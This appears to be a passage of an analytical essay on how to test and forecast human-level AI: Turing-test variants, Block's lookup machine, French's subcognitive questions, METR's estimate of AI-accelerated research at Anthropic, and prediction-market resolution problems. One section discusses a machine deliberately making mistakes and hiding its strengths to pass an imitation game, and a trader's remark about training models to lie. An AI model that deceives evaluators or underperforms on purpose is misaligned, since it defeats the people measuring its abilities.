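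The first test is underpowered. If the machine really were 15 points worse, a test of that size would detect the difference less than a fifth of the time. In the last row, the machine is almost certainly worse than people, but by too little to matter under the chosen margin.

Metaculus's contest in late 2024 shows how an underpowered comparison can mislead. The professionals' lead of 8.9 points was not significant, so someone could have called the bots statistically indistinguishable from them, but the bots lost the next two contests by 17.7 and 20 points. The spring 2026 result is much better evidence of near-equality because its range is far narrower. The two teams would count as equivalent with a margin of five points but not with a margin of three, so researchers have to choose the margin before they see the results.

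TasteVal's results for two other models have the same problem. Fable 5.1 was 1.68 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (range 0.76 to 3.81), and Opus 4.8 was 0.84 times as efficient (range 0.45 to 1.78). Neither differs significantly from the experts, although Fable 5.1's estimate is twice Opus 4.8's. Opus 4.8 might need anywhere from little more than half to more than double the experts' computing time.

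The ForecastBench result is also too imprecise to demonstrate equality. On market questions, Cassi's system was ahead of the superforecasters by 0.0047. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the uncertainty ranges that Dominus gives imply that the true difference could be anywhere from a Cassi lead of about 0.029 to a superforecaster lead of about 0.020. The superforecasters' lead over the market was only 0.0173, plus or minus about 0.017. Cutting that uncertainty to a quarter would take sixteen times as many resolved market questions, or about 900.

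## What can a pass or a failure hide?

Adding questions to a parity test makes the comparison between people and machines more precise, but the result can still mislead. A machine may pass without having the ability the test was meant to detect, or fail despite having that ability and many others.

### A machine that looks everything up

The best-known argument about empty passes comes from the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). By "intelligence" he meant the possession of thought or reason, not whatever makes one person cleverer than another. He distrusted judges. Some might reject an intelligent machine for its "machinish" style, and others are easy to fool: the secretary of ELIZA's creator asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private. Block therefore left judges out and considered a stricter standard, on which a system is intelligent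 if it can reply sensibly to anything anyone might say to it. He argued against this standard as follows:

1. English has a finite number of words and people can type only so many in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite.
2. An enormous team with unlimited time could in principle list every such conversation in which one party always replies sensibly.
3. A simple machine could store the list. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the person's second sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on.
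4. For an hour, this machine would reply sensibly to anything.
5. The machine doesn't think. Block gave it "the intelligence of a toaster".
6. Sensible replies are therefore not enough for intelligence, and it matters how a system produces them.

Most of the argument depends on step 5. Block imagined the programmers writing whatever his Aunt Bertha would have said. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it, and the machine only retrieved it. Block compared this to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but they don't show that he can play chess.

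One objection to Block is that every program owes its abilities to its programmers. Block replied that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as a child does even if its parents worked hard to raise it. His complaint applies only to machines that replay other people's answers. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, agrees that his machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, shows this.

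### How long would the list be?

If the person talking to the machine chooses among ten remarks at each turn, the machine needs 10 stored replies for the first turn and 100 for the second, because any of ten remarks may follow each of the first ten. Eleven exchanges, about the length of Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute games, would take roughly 110 billion replies, which would fit on a few hard disks. But people can say far more than ten things, and with a thousand possible remarks at each turn, eleven exchanges would take about 10³³ replies.

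Shieber, the referee at the first Loebner contest, used this growth to answer Block. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007), he accepted that Block's machine is logically possible and then calculated how long it could keep talking in our universe. By his estimate, each character of English carries about one bit of information, so the number of plausible conversations roughly doubles with every character. At 200 words a minute and five characters a word, that gives:

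| Length of conversation | Characters | Plausible conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 167 | 10⁵⁰ |
| 1 minute | 1,000 | 10³⁰¹ |
| 5 minutes | 5,000 | 10¹⁵⁰⁵ |
| 2 hours | 120,000 | 10³⁶¹²⁴ |

Shieber put the storage capacity of the universe at 10²⁰⁰ bits, which he knew was far too high. A list of that size would run out after about 670 characters, or 140 words, which takes less than a minute to say. If the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the list would still run out after about 800 words, or four minutes of speech.

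The machine also has to fetch each reply in time. A reply stored on the far side of the universe would take billions of years to arrive. *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) finds that allowing for the speed of light cuts the limit on conversation length from 37 seconds to 27. A store with a radius of one mile, holding a terabit in every cubic centimetre, would hold enough replies for less than six seconds of conversation.

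The same arithmetic applies to language models. A model that takes up ten trillion bits, a little over a terabyte, could hold a complete list only for conversations of about 43 characters, or nine words. Making the model a million times larger would raise the limit to 63 characters. So GPT-4.5 wasn't looking up its replies in a complete list during Jones and Bergen's games.

Block had foreseen the problem of size. He was willing to add to the definition that an intelligent system must avoid this explosive growth, but he pointed out that no test of behaviour could check this, because it is a condition on the machine's internal workings. Shieber answered that a long enough conversation does check it, given some very safe assumptions about physics. For practical purposes, Shieber seems to be right. He claimed only that Block's argument fails, not that a machine that passes must be intelligent.

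### Shorter lists

Shieber's calculation rules out a machine that stores every possible conversation, but not one that stores only the conversations a particular judge is likely to start. If developers knew the 30 questions in a parity exam beforehand, their machine could pass by storing 30 answers.

Shieber therefore needed a second step, from how a machine handled the judge's questions to how it would have handled others the judge might have asked. If the judge picks questions at random from a very wide range, the machine soon becomes unlikely to succeed by luck. A machine that could handle only half of all possible questions would have less than a 1 in 500 chance of handling more than 75 out of 100 chosen at random.

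This reasoning fails if anyone can predict the questions. Shieber's example is the "cooked demo", in which the judge keeps to a line of conversation that the program handles well. A reader can't tell the transcript from that of an honest test. Only the judge knows whether the questions were unpredictable, so everybody else has to trust the judge. This matters for the parity question because most forecasters would learn of a pass from a written account of an exam they hadn't attended.

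How much Block's toaster matters depends on why somebody wants the test. A philosopher who wants to know whether machines think has to care how the machine produces its replies. An employer might be happy with the toaster as long as it kept giving good answers, and has the more ordinary worry that the machine may be unable to do things nobody tested.

### What two hours can't measure

A test result can hide how well a person or machine learns over weeks. A new employee who is slow at first may be excellent after three months, while a machine that forgets each day's work may never improve. Fletcher and Khan (2026) explain in *Pathways to AGI* that several research definitions of general intelligence make continued learning in a changing environment the central requirement. They also distinguish "closed worlds", where somebody has specified the task clearly, from open ones, where goals conflict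 and important information is missing. Nearly all exam questions belong to closed worlds.

An exam can't include long projects. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of the software tasks a model can complete, measured by how long a human programmer would take. The newsletter Understanding AI gives METR's estimates as 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Interviewers with about four minutes for each question would have little chance of noticing this difference between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

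METR estimates the task length at which a model succeeds about half the time, but many jobs need much better odds. A machine that gets 90 per cent of exam questions right would probably beat all three students. But suppose a project has 50 steps, every step has to be right, and nobody checks the work. A machine that is right 90 per cent of the time would complete about one project in 200, and one that is right 99 per cent of the time would complete about 60 per cent. People make mistakes at this sort of rate too, but they often notice and correct them later, which earns little credit in an exam.

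Anthony set no limit on computing, so a machine could pass by using $100,000 worth to answer 30 questions, though no company would employ it at that price. A pass also would not show that a machine could repair a boiler or lift a patient out of bed. Ng's test, which involves several days of remote work, would cover some of the learning and the longer projects, but not the manual work.

### Questions that expose anyone who hasn't lived a human life

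A very capable machine might also fail. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, French (1990) agreed with Turing that a machine that passed the imitation game must be intelligent. But he thought only a machine that had experienced the world as people do could pass, and that the game was therefore almost useless as a test of intelligence.

He illustrated the problem with an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Its two philosophers can't agree on what flying is, so they decide that anything they can't tell apart from a seagull on a radar screen can fly. Their test correctly excludes a thrown pebble, but helicopters, bats and hummingbirds fail it too.

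French's equivalent of the radar screen is the "subcognitive question", which reveals unconscious associations between ideas. The day before the test, the judge puts a set of these questions to a group of people and averages their answers. During the test, the judge asks both contestants the same questions and picks as the human the one whose answers are closer to the average. One version uses reaction times, since people recognise "butter" as a word more quickly if they have just seen "bread". In others, the judge asks the contestants to rate out of ten how good "Flugblogs" is as the name of a breakfast cereal, "Flugly" as the name of a child's teddy bear, dry leaves as a hiding place, or grand pianos as wheelbarrows.

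People find such questions odd but easy. They think of "ugly" and "cuddly" when they hear "Flugly", and remember jumping into piles of leaves. French thought it virtually impossible to program all these associations into a machine.

French thought that any attempt by organisers to ban the questions would fail, because a good test has to include questions about categories and analogies, and people answer those using the same associations. He also doubted that typed messages hide the body. Somebody whose eyes were on their knees would have very different ideas about crawling, long trousers and crowded corridors, and a judge could discover this by asking.

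### Can a machine get the associations from text?

Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, agreed with French that the Turing test is too closely tied to human intelligence, but disagreed that a machine needs a body to answer French's questions. He thought a program could pick up the associations from text, and showed how with a search engine covering about 350 million web pages. For "Flugly", he counted how often capitalised words beginning with "Flu" appeared near "actress", "accountant" and "bear". He fixed the method in advance and allowed himself one attempt at each question.

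Turney used web searches to rate "Flugly" as a name on a scale from 1 to 10. It scored 1 for a glamorous actress, 2 for an accountant in a comedy film and 10 for a teddy bear. French had put them in the same order, though he thought the name suited the accountant well. The evidence was thin, since the actress's score came from a single page out of 12,216, and Turney had to turn each question into a search himself. Still, Turney reports that French seemed to agree the answers looked human.

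Language models learn from far more text, and recent experiments go against French's prediction. Questions about human experiences were among the least useful that Jones and Bergen's judges asked. Human judges could also hardly tell people's answers from a machine's in Zhang and colleagues' word-association task, which is almost exactly what French wanted to test.

However, none of these judges used French's method. He proposed asking 50 to 100 questions and comparing the answers with a measured average, which is a statistical test rather than a conversation. In both sets of data, software detected differences that people missed. French may therefore be right that a machine's associations differ from ours, even if he was wrong about how easily a judge could notice.

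Turing's defenders can point out that he offered his game only as a sufficient condition for intelligence, so a machine that fails may still be intelligent. The philosophers on French's island say the same about helicopters, which fail their test for flight. This answers the logical objection, but in practice people draw conclusions from failures too. If no machine passes by 2040, the parity question will probably resolve "no", and many readers will take that as evidence of how capable AI is.

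The exam is less exposed to French's objection because it has right answers, but the advantage clause could reintroduce the problem. For example, the interviewers might ask everybody to rate twenty household objects as weapons, and give marks for coming close to the human average. A machine that lost marks this way would have shown only that its ratings were unusual.

### Strengths a machine has to hide

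Turing expected a machine in his imitation game to make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, and a more capable machine would have more abilities to hide. For example, one that could summarise a 200-page contract in a second would have to account for the day most people need and take that long too. If it fails, it may be bad at pretending, or its developers may never have trained it to pretend.

An exam doesn't require this pretence, but its scores have a ceiling. The interviewers have to set questions that the students can finish in a few minutes. A machine that is only slightly better than the students could get all 30 right, the same score as a machine that can solve problems that mathematicians have failed to solve for a century.

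### Would the warning come too late?

If judges can always find a machine's weakest ability, adversarial parity is a late signal of AI progress, because the machine passes only once that ability reaches human level. Its strongest abilities may have changed the world by then. Suppose AI overtakes people at mathematics this year and at programming next year, but takes another eight years to understand cluttered photographs. Judges who know about this weakness will keep failing it until then, even as it transforms the work of mathematicians and programmers.

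Recent mathematics gives this argument some support. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day.

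Nobody had given Claude a parity exam, so we can't say it would have failed one. But AI models were obviously weak at some tasks in the same year, such as the education tasks in *Agents' Last Exam*.

Claude also had help from Alpöge. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search, starting from a simpler mathematical setting, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. This help makes the proof weaker evidence of what Claude can do alone, but better evidence that a parity test would give a late warning. A person can make up for a machine's weaknesses, so the two together can transform a field long before the machine could pass the exam, which it has to take without help.

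### Faster research at Anthropic

AI research matters even more here, because AI that speeds it up will make other advances come sooner. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

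The estimate comes mainly from Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's benchmark index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and tentatively estimated that AI's help with the research accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

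Outsiders can't check that last figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. The evidence that progress has sped up is fairly good, at least on tasks with clear answers, but the claim that AI is the main cause depends much more on trusting METR's judgment.

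If METR is right, AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve because developers use more computing power and researchers find better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of the work, so making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much work. Cotra guesses that it takes about ten times as much, because each new idea is harder to find than the last.

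Her answer depends on the assumption that work and computing power matter equally. If work counted for two-thirds, three to five times as much work would be enough. Either figure would mean a very large change in how research gets done, without any machine having passed a strict adversarial test.

Specialists have had trouble recognising this change even when looking for it. METR's May 2026 review criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research at an earlier stage than the report considered. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. A public exam would probably lag further behind, because it would test released models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is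 Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that anyone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace of progress hadn't changed, apart from one sudden jump.

### The case for a late signal

Someone could accept all this and still prefer a late signal. Alpöge and Anthropic's researchers still have jobs, perhaps because of the abilities that AI lacks. If so, it makes sense to use a test that AI can't pass until its weakest ability is good enough.

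Programming shows how a missing ability can hold back the rest. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), giving his own opinion and not METR's, warned that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the researcher gets twice as much done, and no further improvement in coding will help. A reader of Kwa's note on LessWrong similarly argued that faster coding lets a product team test more ideas, but good ideas turn up about as often as before.

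Kwa didn't think the bottleneck was that strict. All his economic models implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, assuming the new code was as good as the old. But replacing researchers would require a machine that can also do the rest of the job.

Fletcher and Khan argue that a system can be superhuman at closed tasks and still be very brittle in open situations. They describe an "Economic Turing Test" proposed by Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders. An AI agent passes the test for a job if an employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI. Mann would call AI transformative once it could pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by the money involved. AI would also pass this test late, and with good reason, because an employer cares about every ability that the job requires.

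The two sides are mostly interested in different events. A strict adversarial test is a poor guide to when AI will start to transform research, and the evidence from 2026 suggests that this has already begun. A machine's weakest ability is the right guide to when it can work without people, provided that the work requires that ability. Employers care whether a machine can keep track of a client's changing instructions, so a judge who defeats it that way has found a significant weakness, while defeating it with the grand piano and the wheelbarrow only delays its passing the test.

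For employers, the signal from Anthony's exam might even come too early. If AI passed the exam years after transforming mathematics, most employers might still need their staff.

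## What do forecasts of parity measure?

Forecasters on Metaculus think a machine will almost certainly pass the parity exam before 2040. The median forecast on Anthony's question was 98 per cent in October 2024 and 96 per cent in November 2025. These medians don't show how strongly some forecasters disagreed. The mean in October 2024 was only 83.2 per cent, which is about what we would see if one forecaster in six had put the chance at 10 per cent and everyone else had put it at 97.5 per cent.

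Other forecasters sound far less confident about human-level AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey on when AI will be able to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert expected this in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

| Event | When people made the forecast | Forecast | Middle half of the range |
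|---|---|---|---|
| A machine passes the parity exam before 2040 | November 2025 | 96% | – |
| A machine passes the Kurzweil–Kapor test before 2030 | October 2025 | 85% | – |
| A machine passes Barnett's long, informed, adversarial Turing test | October 2025 | May 2029 | November 2026 to October 2033 |
| Developers announce a system that meets Barnett's four conditions for general AI | July–October 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |
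| AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals (experts) | April–May 2026 | 2050 | 2039 to 2065 |
| The same (superforecasters) | April–May 2026 | 2047 | – |

The first four rows come from Metaculus. Some of these forecasts move quickly. In June 2026, a list of related questions beside Metaculus' *When will an AI program be better than humans* gave November 2032 as the median date for general AI. Within about four months, Metaculus showed a median two years earlier.

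### Putting the forecasts on one scale

A median date is the date by which forecasters give the event a 50 per cent chance. A 96 per cent chance before 2040 can't be compared directly with a median date of 2050, because it would fit a median of 2028 or 2036 equally well.

The ranges in the table can be converted into rough probabilities of arrival by about 2040. Metaculus forecasters give general AI a 75 per cent chance of arriving by October 2036, so its chance before 2040 must be higher than that. The panel's dates are conditional on this kind of AI arriving before 2100, which the median expert gave only an 80 per cent chance. Experts who expected it gave a 25 per cent chance by 2039, so the overall chance by then is about 0.8 × 0.25, or 20 per cent.

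The same step changes the panel's headline date. The overall chance reaches 50 per cent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 per cent, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That happens about halfway between 2050 and 2065, so the experts' unconditional median is closer to 2057. Both calculations are approximate because they combine the medians of separate answers.

Forecasters put the chance that AI will pass the parity exam before 2040 at 96 per cent. They put the chance of general AI by then at more than 75 per cent, and of AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at about 20 per cent.

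### Different tasks, different forecasters

Much of that spread makes sense because the questions require different things. Anthony's machine has to answer exam questions for two hours, and it can pass even if it loses to one of the three students. The panel's AI has to do at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every such occupation, and do them better than nine in ten of the people paid to do them. It must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labour, whereas Anthony set no limit on cost.

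The same people can give very different forecasts when the definition changes. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters gave a median of 2060 for a system that met conditions close to Barnett's, without the model car requirement. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave only a 13 per cent chance that AI able to fully replace human labour, or transform the economy to a similar degree, would exist by 2070.

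Wording alone seems to account for some of this. In the same survey, superforecasters gave a 3.8 per cent chance that annual world growth would exceed 15 per cent by 2070, but only a 3 per cent chance by 2100, which is inconsistent because the later period includes the earlier one. A commenter on the forum post *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* mentions that in a 2023 survey, AI experts' dates for "high-level machine intelligence" and for the full automation of labour were 69 years apart.

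Forecasts also depend on who makes them. When the 2022 tournament closed, Metaculus forecasters had a median of 2040 for general AI. The tournament's superforecasters gave a date twenty years later, for an easier target. For the wager, the 85 per cent comes from Metaculus, while two markets listed beside Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* put the same event at 52 and 55 per cent in November 2025. Part of that gap may come from how markets work. A trader who thinks the probability is 85 per cent and buys at 55 can expect a return of about 11 per cent a year until the end of 2029, and might earn more by using the play money elsewhere.

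Recent experience favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. For example, the median expert in the panel's own survey predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours.

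That is a weak reason to suspect that 2050 is too late, because someone who misjudged the speed of progress in programming can still be right that some other occupation will take decades.

### Could pass, did pass, counted as a pass

One of these questions normally resolves "yes" only if a system exists that would pass the test, somebody runs the test, and an administrator accepts the result. Even a perfect forecast of AI's abilities would therefore not be enough to predict the resolution.

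Suppose the chance of the first is 0.95. If such a system exists, the chance that somebody tests it is 0.7, and if it passes, the chance that the administrator accepts the result is 0.9. The chance of a "yes" is then

0.95 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.60

Only 5 of the 40 points of doubt in the 60 per cent forecast concern the machines. More than 28 come from the possibility that nobody holds the test, and nearly 7 from the possibility that the administrator rejects the result. A reader who saw only the forecast might wrongly think that forecasters had serious doubts about the machines.

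Forecasters probably arrived at 96 per cent for the parity exam by following Anthony's instruction to assume that the test takes place. Otherwise, by the same arithmetic, each of the three probabilities that multiply to 0.96 would have to be at least 0.96, so forecasters would have to be almost sure that somebody will hold an exam that nobody seems to have held in ten years. If they did follow the instruction, the 96 per cent is a forecast of only the machine's marks and the administrators' verdict, assuming the exam is held.

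Other questions leave out different steps. Manifold's *AGI When?* resolves to the year in which a system exists that is "capable of passing" a high-quality Turing test. Nobody has to stage the test, but somebody has to judge whether a system would pass it. One trader asked how anyone could know that existing AI wouldn't pass already. At the other extreme, Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* resolves "yes" only if the Long Now Foundation announces that Kurzweil has won. That market stood at 60 per cent in July 2025.

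The expert panel doesn't use a test, but its question is still settled by people's judgment. Strictly, its members forecast when more than half of them will agree that AGI exists. If AI met the definition in 2035 but it took until 2040 for more than half the panel to agree, the correct answer would be 2040.

In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave the wager's test an 85 per cent chance of a pass before 2030. Their median date for Barnett's test was May 2029, which implies a chance of only slightly more than 50 per cent by the same deadline. Barnett's test is harder because its judges are experts, but scheduling may also help to explain the gap. The wager's rules provide for a final session in 2029, while Barnett's test has no organiser to set a date.

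Short tests seem to have had little influence on the forecast for Barnett's test. In February 2025, the month before Jones and Bergen released their result for GPT-4.5, the median forecast on Metaculus was February 2029. Eight months later, it was May 2029.

### Why a capable machine can leave a question open

A contest can end before a machine wins it, and after that no improvement in chatbots can produce a winner. According to *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, the Loebner Prize was last held in 2019, without judges. The Metaculus question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) opened two years later. Five people made forecasts, with a median of July 2031. Metaculus resolved the question as "ambiguous" after 33 days.

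A broader Metaculus question, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, attracted 791 forecasters and closed with a forecast of 60 per cent, but it was still unresolved in December 2024. Another Metaculus question asks how many years will separate the passing of the silver test from the first AGI. The median answer in October 2025 was 1.3 years, which can't be turned into a date for AGI unless somebody decides when the silver test was passed.

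The wager has an organiser, but a lack of funding could delay the result. If nobody pays for an early session, a machine that could already pass might go untested until 2029. Kurzweil loses if no machine has passed by the end of that year, even if an untested machine could have.

Developers may also not want to enter. One Manifold trader argued that no company will train a model to lie as much as the test requires, so Kurzweil should lose "by the letter". That seems too strong, since GPT-4.5 needed only a prompt to pass as a teenager. Other traders thought one side might concede without a test. The administrators of each question about the wager would then have to decide whether a concession counts as a pass.

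A claim that a machine has passed the Turing test doesn't necessarily settle the question. In 2014, the organisers of a test announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed. Kurzweil stood to win $20,000 in a bet if a machine passed, but he rejected the claim and published a transcript. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass.

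Administrators can also withdraw a question. Metaculus annulled its question about when an AI program would be better than humans at making Metaculus forecasts. The community estimate was August 2032, but Metaculus' team of bots had matched its professionals by the summer of 2026, so anyone who had treated that estimate as a measure of AI's ability would have been about six years off. Alexander complained that prediction markets and Metaculus are "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria".

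A standing benchmark avoids most of this because the questions, the marking and an organisation to run them already exist. Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024) was about the first ARC-AGI puzzles, so nobody had to wait for a test. The answer was 20 December 2024, about a year and a half before the median forecast. Only four people had made forecasts, so we can learn little about forecasters in general from their error.

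### Three criteria out of four

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, posted that AI had met three of the four conditions for "weakly general" AI, leaving only the Atari game. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he wrote that GPT-4.5 had passed the equivalent of a Loebner test, GPT-3 had solved the Winograd schemas, and GPT-4 had done well enough on the SAT. He added that the companies "could do the funniest thing right now" (quoted in gentic.news' *The Threshold of Weak AGI*), presumably meaning that one of them could have a model play the game.

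Mollick credited three different models, but the question requires one unified system. A trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* had bet on "no" for this reason and because of the game. The objection is sound but has become less important, because a model of late 2026 could very probably do all three tasks, though there is no record of one model doing them.

It is more doubtful that GPT-4.5 met the Turing test requirement, because its games were much shorter than Loebner rounds and its judges may have been less informed than Metaculus' administrators want.

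Even the school mathematics requirement is hard to meet, because the system's training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams. That was a sensible precaution in 2020, when a developer might have trained a program specially for the exam. But if a language model is trained on much of the web, its training data probably includes far more than ten, and its developers would struggle to prove otherwise.

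The best models' results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that they can learn an unfamiliar game without instructions. But those games are turn-based, while Montezuma's Revenge requires well-timed jumps.

Of the four conditions, the pronoun puzzles and school mathematics became easy, the contest that the Turing test condition relied on closed, and AI companies lost interest in the game. The question can't resolve until all four are met, even if the last one is the least important. If each condition has a 90 per cent chance of being demonstrated by some date, and the conditions are independent, the chance that all four will be is only 66 per cent.

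Forecasts for this question have gone backwards as well as forwards:

| When people made the forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| 2023, soon after GPT-4 | 2026 | October 2031 |
| June 2025 | February 2027 | – |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| July–October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The 2022 figures come from Hadshar's post and the 2023 figures from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The later ones come from Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and from lists of questions on Metaculus. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Mollick cited Stefan Schubert's observation that forecasters expected weak AGI later than they had before ChatGPT. By the autumn they no longer did,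 but the median forecast date was still later than it had been in 2023.

Some of this drift happens just because time passes. Suppose forecasters spread their chances evenly over the four years from January 2026 to January 2030, which gives a median of January 2028. If 2026 passes without a result, three years remain and the median becomes July 2028, even if nobody has learned anything about AI. But between June 2025 and June 2026 the actual median moved 16 months later, much more than six. Models improved a great deal in that year, so the extra delay probably came from forecasters becoming less sure that anyone would demonstrate the remaining conditions.

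A developer's credible statement that its system meets the conditions, which involve pronouns, the SAT, a Turing test and a video game, can be enough to resolve the question. A general claim about AGI, like the one that Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported in October 2026, is not enough.

### Moving the goalposts or repairing the test

One response is to ignore the leftover conditions. The blog post *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* considers the weakly general AI question "resolved in spirit" since 2020, thanks mainly to GPT-3 and Agent57, a program that played Atari games. That is much too generous, because these were separate programs, and judges in New Zealand nearly always identified even the far stronger GPT-4-Turbo as a machine. Ignoring the leftover conditions also changes the standard in the machine's favour.

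People often complain that the standard for machine intelligence is raised whenever machines meet it. The Decoder cites computer scientist Larry Tesler's description of this "AI effect", in which intelligence is whatever machines can't do yet. On this view, anyone who now asks for a longer Turing test is refusing to accept that a machine has passed.

Dates help settle some of these arguments. Kurzweil and Kapor agreed on two-hour interviews in 2002, and Barnett asked for expert judges in 2022, both before GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute test. Someone who has insisted on those conditions all along hasn't changed their standard. But someone who used to cite failures in five-minute tests as proof that machines couldn't think can't consistently dismiss a pass because the test was too short.

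A change made afterwards can still be a repair if the test turned out to measure the wrong thing. In The Batch's *New Year Special! Hopes for 2026* (2026), Ng proposes replacing imitation with several days of work. This is a fair example, because his objection that programs could win votes by faking typing errors applied just as well when they were losing. The Atari condition could be repaired too. If it was meant to check that a system can learn from limited experience, a newly written game would now do that better than one whose solution is widely available online.

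The wager's rules allow for such arguments. Kurzweil and Kapor can change the general rules by agreement, but only if a rule is inconsistent, unfair, impossible to carry out, or contrary to Turing's aim of detecting human-level intelligence. That last ground could lead to a dispute if judges identify a machine only because it is too clever. One Manifold trader recalled a suggestion that Kapor would be breaking the spirit of the bet if he claimed victory because a machine wasn't "dumb enough". The trader disagreed, because Kapor had stressed in his argument how hard it would be for a machine to imitate a person exactly. That seems right, since Kapor bet that a machine would fail to imitate a person, and he shouldn't lose because it was good at something else.

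When a proxy no longer measures parity well, the cleanest remedy is to resolve the old question under its old wording and open a new one. Rewriting a question that is still open means scoring people on something they didn't forecast, and it makes earlier forecasts hard to compare with later ones. Metaculus' administrators cleared up a real ambiguity when they explained what sort of judges a Loebner-type test needs. But this gave anyone who had assumed the judges would be easier to fool a reason to move their date later, even if their opinion of AI hadn't changed.
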